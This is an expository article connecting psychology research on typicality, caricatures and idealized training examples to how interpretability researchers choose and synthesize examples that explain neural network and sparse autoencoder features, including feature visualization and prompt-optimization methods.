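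The four meanings do not always pick out the same species. The experts' top choice was white oak, which had a frequency score of zero, though the surveys covered only trees between the street and the sidewalk. The most frequent species, the American elm, ranked fifth. Extreme height was not enough to make a species ideal. The eastern cottonwood was the tallest, at 88 feet, but ranked 29th, probably because experts often classed it as a weed tree.

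The result for height needs some caution, because the researchers added it as a predictor after noticing that it seemed to matter. They also found no purpose that height served, since the experts rarely mentioned shade. They suggest that height sets trees apart from shrubs and other plants. If so, people would notice height most among small trees, but the relationship held across the full range of heights.

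The students' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar a species was. Yet they gave the top rank to the Amur maple, a small tree that few of them had heard of and that the experts ranked 46th. They had only the species' names, and probably assumed that any maple would be like the maples they knew. Similarly, someone who has read a feature's label may use the label alone to judge which examples are good.

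People with different purposes choose different ideals. Height predicted the ratings of landscapers and taxonomists well, but not those of park maintenance workers. Lynch and colleagues also describe a study by Scott Atran in which American students picked small perching birds as "true" birds. The Itzaj Maya of Guatemala picked the wild turkey, which they described as tasty and very beautiful, though it is not much like the other birds.

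People can judge the same examples differently depending on what the category is called. In *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, Rein, Goldwater and Markman repeated an experiment by Barsalou in which students learned to tell two groups of teachers apart by their hobbies. Everyone in one group jogged daily, weekly or monthly, and most also shared some of three other hobbies. When the researchers called this group "physical education teachers", students rated the daily joggers as better examples. When they called it "Q programming language teachers", how often the teachers jogged made no overall difference, and students rated those with the most shared hobbies as the best examples.

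The students also guessed what percentage of a group would do some unknown activity, given that one teacher did it. The label didn't affect their guesses. Students generalized more from teachers who shared more hobbies with the group, and how often a teacher jogged had no effect.

The same split appeared with everyday categories. People rated an ideal job as a better example of a job than an average one (6.8 versus 5.1 on an 11-point scale). But when asked how many other jobs would share an unknown property with each, they gave the average job the higher rating (6.1 versus 4.4). People apparently know that the best example of a category may be a poor guide to its other members.

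That knowledge may not help someone looking at a feature. The participants in Rein and colleagues' experiments already knew what jobs are like, or had studied every teacher in both groups, so they could tell which members were unusual. A person who sees only the nine photographs that activate a feature most strongly has nothing to compare them with. They can tell from the caption "top activations" that these inputs are extreme, but not what the other inputs look like.

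### Caricatures

People can also form an extreme idea of a category because they learned it by contrast with another. When they learn two categories side by side, they may remember each as further from the other than it really is. Psychologists use the word caricature for any example that exaggerates what separates its category from a contrasting one, as a cartoonist exaggerates whatever makes a politician's face different from other faces.

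Davis and Love (2008), in *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition*, measured this with 188 students and four categories of rectangles. The rectangles varied in height and in the position of a short line along the base. The average height was 15 mm in two categories and 21 mm in the other two, and the average line position was also either 15 mm or 21 mm. Some students only had to choose between categories that differed in height, and others only between categories that differed in line position. Afterwards, the students adjusted an on-screen rectangle until it looked like the average member of each category.

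On the dimension they had used to tell the categories apart, the students' averages were off by 1.7 mm, away from the rival category. If both categories shift by that amount, a real gap of 6 mm becomes a remembered gap of about 9.5 mm. The students also rated rectangles as more typical the further the rectangles were from the rival category. Other students had to use both dimensions, and their averages shifted by a little over 0.9 mm on each.

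Davis and Love explain the shift as a side effect of learning from mistakes. In their model, each category has a remembered center $x$. An item at position $x_j$ activates the category by an amount $a$, which is highest when the item is exactly at the center. After feedback, the center moves by

$$\Delta x = \eta\,(t - a)\,a\,\frac{x_j - x}{s^2},$$

where $t$ is the activation the item should have produced, $s$ is the width of the category and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For an item from the rival category, $t$ is zero, so $t - a$ is negative and the center moves away from the item. Suppose the center for short rectangles is at 15 mm and an 18 mm rectangle from the tall category activates it. The center will drop below 15 mm, which makes the same mistake less likely. Members of the short category pull the center back, but it can settle below their true average.

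The model doesn't explain the errors on the dimension that students could ignore. There, each remembered average was wrong by 0.7 mm in the opposite direction, toward the other categories. A different effect may be responsible. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho report in *Categorization and Concepts* that people who reproduce an item from memory produce a compromise between that item and its category. Students who had no reason to separate tall rectangles from short ones may have treated them all as one group and remembered each average as closer to the middle of that group.

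The examples that activate a feature most strongly are somewhat like caricatures, because a neuron or SAE feature computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot x + b$, which does not peak at the average member of a category. Suppose a unit separates tall rectangles from short ones by computing height in millimeters minus 18. An average tall rectangle, at 21 mm, gives an activation of 3, and an unusually tall one, at 25 mm, gives 7. The example with the highest activation is therefore the tallest one available, which is also the one least like the short category. In a prototype model, by contrast, similarity to the tall category would peak at 21 mm and fall beyond it.

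Real activity can't grow without limit, but the maximum still differs from the average. If every input produced activity of the same total length, the highest activation would come from activity pointing entirely along $w$. That input would contain only what the feature responds to, while an average input also contains what usually comes with it.

"Caricature" suits some features better than others. An image classifier is trained to tell rival labels apart, so a unit's weights may well emphasize the differences between them. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activity, without rival labels, so "ideal" is a safer word for its features. Templeton and colleagues describe a transit infrastructure feature whose strong examples include trains, tunnels and ferries, and whose weak ones include instructions about which holes to put particular parts through. The trains and tunnels are clear cases, but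 whether they are also average depends on everything else that activates the feature.

### How far the top is from the bulk

A calculation shows how unrepresentative the strongest examples could be. Suppose a million inputs activate a feature and their activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Low values are then the most common, and the proportion of inputs with an activation above $a$ is $e^{-a}$. Half of the activations are therefore below $\ln 2$, or about 0.7.

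To find the expected maximum, put the inputs in order of activation. The lowest is expected to be $1/n$, the next is higher by $1/(n-1)$, and so on up to the last step, which is 1. Adding the steps gives

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58,$$

which is about 14.4 for a million inputs. Half of this maximum is 7.2, and $e^{-7.2}$ is about 0.00075, so only about 750 of the million inputs get even halfway to the top.

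The expected activation of the twentieth-strongest input, found by leaving out the last 19 steps, is 10.8. A set of 20 top-activating examples would therefore run from 10.8 to 14.4, and even the weakest would activate the feature more than 15 times as strongly as the median input. If a researcher instead picked 20 activating inputs at random, the chance that any of them reached half the maximum would be only 1.5%.

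Strong activations make up little of the total even when each input is weighted by its activation. Under the same assumption, the inputs above half the maximum account for about 0.6% of the feature's total activation. Their larger effect on the model would justify giving them more attention only if that effect grew much faster than the activation.

The exponential distribution is an assumption, chosen because it makes the arithmetic easy, and real features can look different. Zimmermann and colleagues reported a distribution with a smooth hump for units in image networks, whereas an exponential curve is highest at zero and falls from there. How far the maximum is above the median depends mostly on how quickly the upper tail thins out. If activations followed the positive half of a bell curve, which has a much thinner tail, the expected maximum would be about seven times the median instead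 of 21 times. About one input in 80 would then reach half the maximum, instead of one in 1,300. The top 20 would still be a tiny and unusual part of the whole, though less extreme.

A large difference in activation also doesn't prove that the inputs differ in meaning. A feature for the word "bridge" could respond to that word at every activation strength, in which case its strongest examples would represent the rest well. That isn't true of the dog-and-grass feature, and the only way to tell the two cases apart is to look at examples with weaker activations.

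### What "prototype" means in a prototype network

Machine learning also uses the word "prototype" in a sense that is easy to confuse with the psychological one. A prototype network classifies images by comparing them with examples from its training data. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. To identify a bird, it might match the head in a new photograph to the head of a particular clay-colored sparrow in the training set, and show the two side by side.

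ProtoPNet first turns a photograph into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. A prototype is another list of the same length, and the network learns several for each species. It finds the squared distance $d^2$ between a prototype and every patch, and converts it into a similarity score,

$$\ln \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match scores 9.2, and a patch at a distance of 1 scores only 0.7. The network keeps the highest score for each prototype and adds up these scores, with weights, to choose a species.

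During training, ProtoPNet regularly replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. Each prototype then corresponds exactly to a piece of a real photograph, and the user sees that piece. A psychologist would call this an exemplar, or part of one, because it is an individual case and not an average.

ProtoPNet also differs from an ordinary feature in that its score peaks at the prototype itself, so the strongest match is the closest one, not the most exaggerated. But the prototype needn't be a typical patch for its species. Training rewards the network for keeping prototypes close to some patch in each image of their own species and far from patches of other species. The pressure away from other species resembles the one in Davis and Love's model and could push a prototype toward whatever is most distinctive about its own species.

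Showing people a real patch doesn't remove all doubt about what the network is comparing. The network measures the distance between lists of numbers, and two patches can be close by that measure without looking alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that deliberately crafted noise could make ProtoPNet match parts of birds that people would never consider similar. JPEG compression, which people barely notice, could also change its similarity scores. The crafted noise is a somewhat artificial test, since nobody is attacking most classifiers, but the compression result is harder to dismiss because compressed images are so common.

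Even when a match looks sensible, a single patch can't show which of its properties the network is using. If the patch shows the head of a red bird, the network might be responding to its color, shape or texture. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That, Because...*, changed properties such as hue and texture in the images and measured how much the similarity score fell. A large fall after a change of hue, for example, indicates that color was important, and the user can read this next to the patch.

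*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single point with a region, so that a prototype covers every training patch within a certain distance of its center, and the user sees several of them. If the patches include red heads, red wings and red tails, the common property is probably color. This brings the method closer to family resemblance, because the user can see what varies within the concept as well as what stays the same. The patches still have to be varied enough, because several nearly identical red heads would be as ambiguous as one.

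People's sense of similarity may differ from the network's measure of it. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches were, and the ratings often disagreed with the model's scores. Participants also tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong. A real example can therefore be convincing without showing why the model treated it as a match.

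## Which training examples teach people a category best

Psychologists measure how much the choice of examples matters by training groups on different examples of the same categories and then testing everyone on the same new items. In several experiments, people learned more from an unrepresentative set of examples than from one that fairly represented the test items.

### Idealized training

Chance partly determines which category some cases fall into. The stronger baseball team usually wins, but not always, and two X-rays that look alike can come from one patient with a tumor and one without. *Determinants of learning difficulty and boundary uncertainty in unidimensional category learning* (Giguère and Love, 2011) compares training on actual examples with training on idealized ones. Idealizing a training set means removing its ambiguous cases or giving them the more likely label. In baseball,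 relabeling would turn an upset into a win for the stronger team.

In two of the three studies, participants learned perceptual categories while the researchers varied how widely the training items were scattered and whether the feedback was actual or idealized. In the third, participants trained on actual or idealized baseball results and then predicted the outcomes of real games. In all three studies, people were tested on actual items and did better after idealized training.

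The same researchers proposed an explanation in a 2013 paper, which Bownds (2013) quotes at length in *Training our ability to make decisions on uncertain outcomes*. When people classify something, they retrieve only a few similar memories, and chance partly decides which ones. If those memories happen to be unusual, they give the less likely answer.

Suppose 70% of the lines of a certain length belong to category A and the rest to category B. The best policy for that length is to always answer A, which is right 70% of the time. A person who retrieves a single memory answers A only 70% of the time, and is right in $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of cases. Retrieving three memories and going with the majority raises this to 61%. More training doesn't help, because the extra memories have the same 70–30 mix. But if the trainer labels every line of this length A, all the memories agree,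 and retrieving one is enough to be right 70% of the time.

The improvement depends on how the experimenter scores the test. A person trained on idealized examples will pick the more likely category more reliably, but will also believe that lines of this length always belong to A. If the experimenter asked how often those lines belong to A, the idealized group should do worse. A radiologist deciding whether to order a biopsy needs to know both which answer is more likely and how uncertain it is.

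Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, tested the method on real mammograms, which participants classified as normal or tumorous. One group trained only on images that had proved relatively unambiguous in a preliminary study, and the other trained on a representative range. The first group was more accurate on a test that included various kinds of image, but it had difficulty with test images that were very unlike the ones it had trained on.

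If someone has learned a feature from its clearest examples, a wrong label is most likely to show up on the inputs least like those examples.

### Computing the best training set

Giguère and Love used their own judgment to decide how to idealize a training set. A computer can decide instead if it has a model of the learner. In ordinary machine learning, a program gets examples and searches for a model that fits them. Machine teaching reverses this, so the program gets a model of the learner and searches for the examples that would teach that learner best.

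In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues had people sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. On a scale from 0 to 1, lines above 0.5 are more likely to belong to the "long" category and lines below 0.5 to the "short" one. Even the best rule, which divides the lines at 0.5, misclassifies 21.6% of test lines.

The model of the learner is a version of Nosofsky's generalized context model. Let $S_{\text{long}}$ be a line's summed similarity to the long lines in training, and $S_{\text{short}}$ its summed similarity to the short ones. The probability that the learner answers "long" is

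$$q = \frac{(b + S_{\text{long}})^\gamma}{(b + S_{\text{long}})^\gamma + (b + S_{\text{short}})^\gamma}.$$

The constant $b$ stands for irrelevant memories that also come to mind. A larger exponent $\gamma$ makes choices more decisive, and Patil and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the learner's capacity to retrieve memories. This interpretation comes from a related model in which a person retrieves memories one at a time. Each memory moves a running total one step toward "long" or one step toward "short", and the person answers when the total is $\gamma$ steps from where it started. This procedure gives the same probabilities as the formula, so a low $\gamma$ describes someone who decides after retrieving only a few memories.

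Fitting the model to people's answers in one of the 2013 idealization experiments gave $b = 5.07$, $\gamma = 4.80$, and a rate of 2.96 for how fast similarity falls with distance. For comparison, the researchers created a high-capacity learner with the same settings but a $\gamma$ ten times as large.

The search then works as follows. The program proposes 20 training lines and labels each one according to its side of 0.5. For each of 60 evenly spaced test lines, it calculates the chance of a wrong answer. If a line of length $z_j$ is really long with probability $p_j$, and the learner answers "long" with probability $q_j$, the average error is

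$$\frac{1}{60} \sum_{j=1}^{60} \big[\, p_j (1 - q_j) + (1 - p_j)\, q_j \,\big].$$

The program adjusts the 20 lengths to make this average as small as possible. It could also choose the labels, but searching over labels and lengths together is much harder, so the researchers fixed the labels.

For the low-capacity learner, the best set had ten lines between 0.119 and 0.135 and ten between 0.865 and 0.881. These two clumps are far from the boundary, though not at the ends of the range. The high-capacity learner had no single best set. Only the pair of lines closest to the boundary made a difference, and any set in which that pair was symmetrical around 0.5 was equally good. Patil and colleagues picked two of these. One had a clump just on either side of the boundary, at 0.435 and 0.565, and the other had lines spread evenly outward. They also drew random training sets, in which the labels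 included the natural exceptions. The model predicted these test errors:

| Training set | Low-capacity learner | High-capacity learner |
|---|---|---|
| Clumped far from the boundary | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Spread | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| Clumped near the boundary | 0.397 | 0.216 |
| Random (average) | 0.332 | 0.262 |

A test line of length 0.3 shows where the differences come from. If we treat the far clumps as ten lines at 0.13 and ten at 0.87, the test line's summed similarity is 6.04 to the short clump and 1.85 to the long one. Adding 5.07 to each gives 11.11 and 6.91, a ratio of 1.61. Raising this ratio to the power 4.80 gives 9.7, so the low-capacity learner answers "short" with probability 0.91.

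With the near clumps, the same line has a similarity of 6.70 to the short lines and 4.56 to the long ones. The first is slightly higher than before, and the second is much higher. The ratio drops to 1.22 and the probability of answering "short" drops to 0.72. For the high-capacity learner, even a ratio of 1.22 makes "short" almost certain, because the exponent is so large.

Clumps at the very ends of the range would be worse than the far set for this line. The probability of "short" would be 0.86, because the short clump would be too distant to stand out as clearly from the irrelevant memories. So the most extreme examples are not the best ones even in this model, which was built to capture the benefits of idealizing.

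### What 600 people learned

Patil and colleagues tested these predictions on 600 people recruited online, each of whom trained on one of the four kinds of set. In each training trial, a line appeared somewhere on the screen, the participant chose a category, and the word "Correct" or "Wrong" replaced the line. After 20 trials, participants classified the 60 test lines without feedback.

During training, people in the far group chose the category that matched the best rule 89.9% of the time, compared with 65.2% in the random group. This difference is weak evidence about learning, because the far group had easier lines and consistent feedback. In the test, where everyone saw the same lines, the far and spread groups both did better than the near and random groups. They also put lines of neighboring lengths in opposite categories less often. The far and spread groups did not differ reliably.

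The near group had a higher expected error than the random group, as the low-capacity model predicts, whereas the high-capacity model predicts the opposite. The near group's higher error is striking because every label in its training set agreed with the best rule, while the random set contained misleading ones.

When the two near lines were shown side by side, 97% of participants could tell which was longer, so poor eyesight was not the cause. But in training, they saw one line at a time, at an unpredictable position, and had to judge its length against lines they remembered. A difference in length may be much less obvious from memory.

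The model was far less successful at predicting individuals' errors. Everyone in the random group had a different training set, so the model predicted a different error for each person. The correlation between predicted and observed error was 0.27 for the low-capacity model and 0.20 for the high-capacity one, which account for about 7% and 4% of the variation between people. The case for limited capacity therefore comes almost entirely from the group averages.

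### The reviewers' objections

In the conference's published reviews of *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, one reviewer objected that the program was almost bound to recommend idealized sets, because the researchers had already required every label to match its side of the boundary. The authors replied that idealizing also means playing down ambiguous cases, and that the program had moved the lines away from the boundary although they had not required it to.

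Both are right about different parts of the method, which assumed clean labels but arrived at the positions as a result. The experiment suggests that positions matter, since the near group did badly despite its clean labels. It can't show how much clean labels help, because no group saw randomly chosen lines with clean labels.

Two reviewers thought the random sets were a weak baseline, and one added that the best set did not beat them by much. The authors answered that they wanted to compare two models of the learner that differ only in $\gamma$, not to show that idealized sets beat random ones. That is a fair defense of the paper as psychology, but the comparison between the far and spread sets is more useful to someone choosing examples. The experiment found no reliable difference between those two sets. People did just as well with a range of cases, including some fairly close to the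 boundary, as with only clear cases.

A reviewer also suspected that idealized training would help machines when the training set is small. The predicted errors support this, since even the high-capacity learner's error falls from 0.262 with random sets to 0.216 with idealized ones. With only 20 examples, a few exceptions near the boundary can shift where any learner places it. Part of the benefit of clean labels is therefore unrelated to human memory, and that part should shrink as the number of examples grows.

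The same reviewer pointed out that limited memory usually favors recent examples, but the model ignores the order in which people see them. The authors agreed that this was the next problem to work on.

This reviewer also asked how a teacher would know which cases are ambiguous in real tasks, a question that is especially important for features. The authors pointed to the mammogram study, where a preliminary study had identified the clear cases. But a feature's activation for a given input is a fixed number, so there are no chance exceptions to remove. An empty lawn that activates a supposed "dog" feature is a real example of what the feature responds to, even though it looks like a labeling mistake. A researcher who removed such images to make the explanation clearer would teach people the wrong concept.

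### Similar examples or varied ones

Older research seems to favor varied examples. In their 1968 dot-pattern experiments, Posner and Keele trained some people on slight distortions of each prototype and others on larger ones. The people trained on larger distortions took longer to learn the categories but were better at classifying new patterns that were even more distorted. Homa and Vosburgh reported in 1976 that varied training was particularly useful when a category had many training examples.

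Evidence from pictures of everyday objects is similar. In *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars*, people practiced recognizing images of objects over several days. They saw one example of each object in one set and four of each in another. Practice with four examples carried over better to new examples of the same objects, although practice with one also helped. Some of the improvement also carried over to objects that had not appeared in training, so that part must come from general practice at the task.

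In *Training Set Coherence and Set Size Effects on Concept Generalization and Recognition*, Bowman and Zeithamova (2020) varied the number of training examples and their coherence, meaning how similar the examples were to the category average. People then classified new items at various distances from that average. Those who had trained on more coherent sets did better, even on the items furthest from the average. The number of examples had little effect. An earlier version of the paper also reports a greater reliance on prototypes in its title, *Coherent category training enhances generalization and increases reliance on prototype representations*.

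Coherent examples can help when a learner sees only a few, as a calculation shows. Take cartoon animals with eight two-valued features, like those in Bowman and colleagues' brain-imaging study. If every training animal differs from its prototype in one feature, any particular feature matches the prototype in seven animals out of eight. If every animal differs in three features, it matches in only five out of eight. With five randomly chosen animals, the chance that most of them have the wrong value for a given feature is under 2% in the first, coherent set and 28% in the second, scattered one. A learner who followed the majority in the scattered set would therefore get about two of the eight features wrong, on average. Showing nine animals from that set would reduce the chance of error for each feature only to 22%.

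How long people train probably explains some of the disagreement. Posner and Keele's participants trained until they had mastered the patterns, so those with harder patterns got more practice. When the amount of practice is fixed, people will have learned less about a scattered category by the time they are tested. The experiments also differ in the amounts of variety they compare. Going from one example to four first shows people what can change within a category, but making an already varied set more scattered may only hide what its members share.

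Coherent examples help people learn a category only if the set is centered in the right place. A feature's strongest examples are often very coherent but may be centered in the wrong place, so Bowman and Zeithamova's result doesn't support showing them. A viewer shown nine dogs on lawns could learn the center of that set perfectly and still be wrong about most of what activates the dog-and-grass feature.

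More recent work on realistic scenes also finds an advantage for easy examples. Rahman, Newton and Wammes (2026), in *Gist-first Learning Facilitates Category Abstraction Across GAN-generated Scene Space*, used a generative adversarial network, a kind of image generator, to make pictures of rooms such as kitchens. They took points on a plane in the generator's internal space, so the rooms changed gradually from one point to the next. Participants sorted scenes from the middle of the plane into categories and got feedback. One group saw many more scenes near the boundary between the categories than the other group did.

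The group with easier scenes did better in training, especially on the hardest scenes, even though the other group had practiced those three times as much. It also did better on new scenes from outside the trained region and from another part of the generator's space, but not on new scenes from within the trained region. Rahman and colleagues conclude that people who had learned the broad distinction could use it to judge difficult cases.

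This study is closer to explaining a feature than a study of line lengths is, because rooms differ in many ways and people have to work out which differences matter. But the experimenters arranged the scenes so that the relevant difference grew with distance from the boundary. Strong activation doesn't guarantee a larger relevant difference, because it can come from dogs and grass together.

### From easy to hard

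Training can include both clear and difficult cases by showing them in sequence. People seem to teach this way without being told to. In a 1997 study by Avrahami and colleagues, participants who chose examples to teach a category tended to start with clear members and leave borderline cases for later.

In *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?* (2013), Pashler and Mozer tested when it helps to start training with exaggerated differences between categories and gradually make them smaller, a method called fading. When the categories differed only in the length of a line or the duration of a stimulus, fading made training easier but did not improve performance on the final test. When the lines also varied in ways irrelevant to the categories, fading improved final test performance considerably. Fading also helped people learn a difference in color saturation while hue and brightness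 varied, but this benefit disappeared after the feedback stopped.

Exaggeration probably helps by showing people what to pay attention to. When several features vary at once, a large difference in length makes it easier to notice that length is the one that matters. People don't need this help when only length varies. Pashler and Mozer argue that fading should therefore be useful for natural categories, which vary in many irrelevant ways.

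*The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* (Roads, Xu and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence that people learn to classify skin lesions better when they start with easy examples and progress to hard ones. Roads and colleagues collected 237 images of melanomas and benign lesions, with diagnoses confirmed by a dermatologist. They sorted the images into easy, medium and hard groups, each with equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions. In one condition, participants learned to classify all the easy images before going on to the medium ones and then the hard ones, with feedback after every answer.

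For a feature, the order would work only if the early examples exaggerated the right thing. Suppose someone sees dogs on lawns first, then terriers in kitchens, and finally empty lawns. The dogs on lawns exaggerate both causes of the feature's activation at once. Starting with plain portraits of dogs and plain pictures of grass, and combining them later, would make each cause clear from the beginning. But the plain images activate the feature less strongly, so a procedure that works down from the strongest example would show the combined images first.

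### The question that goes with the examples

People can learn different things from the same examples if the task is different. In *The effect of training methodology on knowledge representation in categorization*, Hélie, Shamloo and Ell (2017) showed 61 students striped patterns from four categories that differed in stripe angle. The average angles were about 17, 38, 59 and 80 degrees for categories A, B, C and D. Half the students answered questions such as "A or B?" and "C or D?". The other half answered questions such as "Is this an A?", where any pattern that wasn't an A came from B.

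After 500 training trials, both groups had to separate B from C for the first time. Students who had answered "A or B?" could not apply what they had learned to the new pair. They had learned that B was steeper than A and that C was less steep than D, which is not enough to tell B from C. Students who had answered yes-or-no questions were more likely to have learned what the members of each category were like, and they could still use that knowledge when the alternatives changed.

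A second experiment found a limit to the effect. When people had to combine the angle and width of the stripes instead of following a simple rule, most of them learned what each category was like, whichever question they had answered.

The order of examples can have a similar influence. According to work by Carvalho and Goldstone that Hélie and colleagues summarize, seeing several members of one category in a row leads people to notice what those members share, while alternating between categories leads them to notice how the categories differ.

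Both findings apply to image tests such as Borowski and colleagues'. If the strongly activating images all show dogs on lawns and the weakly activating ones all show cats on carpets, a viewer can tell them apart just by whether the scene is outdoors. A viewer who has learned only this difference will have trouble when the test compares two outdoor scenes. Looking through the strong images together before seeing any weak ones could make it easier to notice what else they have in common. Viewers would still need carefully chosen non-responding images, such as near misses, to learn which of those common properties an image must have for the unit to respond.

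### When the examples stay in view

The memory argument for idealized training is weaker when people don't have to remember the examples. In Patil and colleagues' experiment, each training line disappeared as soon as the participant answered. An explanation of a feature normally keeps all its examples on the screen, and a language model writing a description has every passage in its input at once.

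If limited retrieval is the whole problem, such a viewer should resemble the high-capacity learner, who learns equally well from the far, spread and near sets. Researchers would then lose nothing by showing images close to the boundary, and could choose them for what they reveal. Finding the relevant property first would still help, because the difficulty of finding it comes from having too many possible explanations, not from forgetting.

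But leaving the examples in view may not remove the limit completely. A person can look at nine photographs and still compare a new one with only the two or three that catch their attention. The exponent $\gamma$ might also measure something other than memory. One reviewer of *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* doubted that $\gamma$ was linked to memory, and the formula would fit equally well if people retrieved every example but were indecisive about the answer. The authors replied that the high-capacity model performed well with every training set, but so would a more decisive learner with the same memories.

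To help settle this, the experiment could keep the 20 training lines and their labels on the screen while people classify the test lines. If the near group then caught up with the far group, memory had probably held it back before. If it still did worse, clear examples would be worth showing even to someone who can look at all the examples at once.

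## Synthesized examples: how they are made and whether they can be trusted

Synthesizing examples gives someone studying a feature more control than using photographs, in which dogs often appear with lawns, collars and owners. A psychologist can have even more control, for instance by drawing a line of exactly the right length to fall just inside a category boundary. The best-known synthesis method, feature visualization, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an image that strongly activates a feature.

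### Building an image from noise

For any image, a computer can work out how much a feature's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This list of numbers is the gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, whereas feature visualization leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. If $f(x)$ is the activation for image $x$, each step, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes it, is

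$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This procedure, gradient ascent, usually ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. A very different image might still activate the feature more.

Without further constraints, the result tells a person very little. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that the image fills with noise and fine repeating patterns, to which the network responds strongly. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. To keep the image legible, researchers subtract a penalty from the activation and maximize the difference:

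$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, f(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big].$$

Here $R(x)$ measures how unnatural the image is, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and so penalizes fine-grained noise.

An invented example shows what the penalty does. Suppose an image consists of a smooth shape in amount $a$ and a fine checkerboard in amount $b$, and the activation is $3a + 4b$. Without a penalty, each step adds four parts of checkerboard for every three parts of shape. With a penalty of $a^2 + 8b^2$, weighted by $\lambda = 0.5$, the maximum is at $a = 3$ and $b = 0.5$, so the image has six times as much shape as checkerboard. A person can recognize the shape but would not guess that the feature is more sensitive to the checkerboard.

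Researchers use other constraints too. In the 2017 method, the program randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each of 2,560 steps, so only patterns that survive these changes can grow. It also builds the image from waves instead of separate pixels, which makes fine noise slower to form. A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

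Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place these options on a spectrum from unconstrained optimization to dataset examples. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but also bring back misleading correlations. An image from a powerful generator can therefore have much the same problem as a photograph, because the generator has learned that dogs often appear on lawns.

### Fixing the magnitude

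The 2017 method works poorly on many newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, trace the problem to excess fine detail. Any image is a sum of striped waves of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its contrast, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark stripes fall. The 2017 method optimizes both and boosts the broad waves. When Fel and colleagues tried it on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a grid of patches, the resulting images still had far more energy in the narrow waves than photographs do.

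Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes and optimizes only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\, f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \,\big].$$

Here $r$ holds the average magnitudes across a large collection of photographs, $\varphi$ holds the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The program averages over random changes $\tau$, which crop the image and add a little noise. Because the magnitudes come from $r$, every image it considers starts with the mix of broad and narrow waves found in an average photograph, so the program needs no penalty or $\lambda$. Recognizable shapes can still form, because people recognize objects mostly by phase.

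Fel and colleagues used MACO and the 2017 method to make images for the classes of a vision transformer, then gave the images to six other classifiers. On average, these classifiers assigned the intended class to 64% of the MACO images and 40% of the others. That is good evidence that MACO's images are recognizable, but not that they are faithful to the transformer. If a network's concept of a shark is unusual, other networks should misclassify an accurate image of it.

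Making the images more realistic can also weaken the activation. In another transformer, removing the random crops and noise raised the activation of the target class from about 5 to 12 but made the images less like photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a feature that depends on an unnatural mix of waves may require images that MACO rules out.

### Optimized and model-written text

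Gradient ascent doesn't transfer directly to text, because a word can't become slightly more like another word in the way that a pixel can become slightly brighter. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient only to suggest which tokens to swap. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a text $t$ that maximizes

$$f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{p_i},$$

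where $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. The penalty is large for gibberish, whose tokens are hard to predict.

In the experiments, EPO keeps eight texts of 12 tokens, each with a different $\lambda$. In every round, it makes 32 copies of each text and replaces one token in each copy, choosing from the 512 candidates that the gradient ranks highest for that position. It then runs all 256 copies through the model and keeps the best one for each $\lambda$. After 300 rounds, the eight texts range from fluent ones to less readable ones that activate the feature more strongly.

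One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". EPO showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that combinations such as "ie for example" activate it strongly. A dataset search would be unlikely to find such phrases. But EPO often gets stuck, and the highest activation it reached ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs from different starting texts. Thompson and colleagues note that many unrelated texts activate the neuron up to about 5, so the optimized phrases show only what activates it at the top of its range.

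*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO and two improved versions on 205 SAE features. Even counting only reasonably fluent text, each method produced text that activated the feature more strongly than the strongest dataset example for about 95% of the features. GPT-4o, which was given the strongest examples and the feature's label, did so for only 17%. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", but its label misled GPT-4o. EPO's texts activated that feature strongly because EPO follows the gradient and doesn't use the label.

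A language model can learn from its mistakes if it is shown the activations. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a model read ten strongly activating texts and suggest four explanations. For each explanation, the model writes a text that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation or tries another text. One feature was already labelled as responding to negative contractions ending in "n't", but the texts with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it at all. It turned out to respond to "can't".

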